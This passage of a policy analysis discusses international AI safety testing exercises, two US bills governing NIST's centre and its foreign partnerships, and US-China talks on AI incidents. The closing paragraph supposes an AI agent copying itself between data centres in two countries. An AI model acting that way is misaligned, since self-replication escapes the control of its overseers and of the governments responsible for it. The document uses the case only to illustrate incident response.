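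- In 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led an exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested academic knowledge, several languages and whether the model invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in how teams ran the tests affected the scores.
- In early 2025, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages, and AI systems that marked the answers did not always agree with human reviewers.
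- Later in 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, while Britain led tests of their hacking ability. The teams concentrated on finding problems with the tests themselves.

Agents make these problems harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made in the process. Two countries could give the same agent different scores if one checked every step and the other checked only the booking.

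The exercises give developers a reason to want common methods, because a company that has to satisfy several institutes would rather prepare for one kind of test than ten. They have not established which models are safe. The United States is missing from the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises, which name the other nine members. But the centre has continued to work directly with Britain, as on Kimi K3, so it has not withdrawn from international testing altogether.

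### Coalitions or exchanges

Section 111 of S. 3952 would require the head of NIST to seek "alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments. These coalitions would promote American technical standards abroad, share research data and develop advice on securing AI models. Members would need to be scientifically advanced, protect intellectual property sufficiently, and have their own safety standards and export controls. Kenya, which belongs to the international network, might not qualify, but the centre could still work with it outside a coalition because the bill would allow separate work with emerging economies.

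China could not join until the US Trade Representative found that it had complied with the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. The office has criticized China's record for years, so such a finding is unlikely soon. Even then, American officials would have to send Congress a report justifying cooperation and assessing the risks to security, technology and human rights. The trade condition makes sense for a coalition meant to promote fair competition and American standards, but it is much less relevant to whether two governments should warn each other about a dangerous model.

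As introduced, H.R. 9363 would let the director share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in foreign adversaries such as China. It would not require the director to do so, whereas S. 3952 would require NIST to seek foreign partners.

The House bill limits public release of developers' information and its use by American regulators, but developers may object that it lets the director share the information privately with an institute abroad. If the director sent test results to the EU AI Office, the European Commission might use them to investigate the company, even though an American regulator could not. A testing agreement could forbid such sharing, or Congress could require the developer's consent. S. 3952 avoids the problem by limiting confidential material to the company and the centre, but a British tester would then have to get it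 from the company.

### The dialogue with China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ little except that the US account uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". In November, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would also share best practices for testing advanced models, which is close to the centre's own job.

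The talks have produced few public results so far. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day President Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

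Neither bill would stop the president from holding these talks or running the incident channel. S. 3952 excludes China from coalitions but does not bar all talks with it. The bill's separate ban on using the centre's resources would probably keep a Chinese state laboratory from getting unpublished test software or help from the centre's staff, though the laboratory could still read any guideline on NIST's website. H.R. 9363 excludes institutes in China from the exchanges it permits but does not prohibit exchanges with them, though a cautious director would probably treat the exclusion as a prohibition.

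Suppose Chinese officials used the channel to report that an AI agent was copying itself between data centres in both countries. Under either bill, the centre could analyse the agent for American diplomats, who could pass on the centre's findings. But under H.R. 9363, the centre's engineers might not feel free to speak directly to the Chinese engineers who first saw the problem. An exception for urgent incidents, requiring the secretary of state's approval, would let them do so without opening the centre's ordinary work to China.
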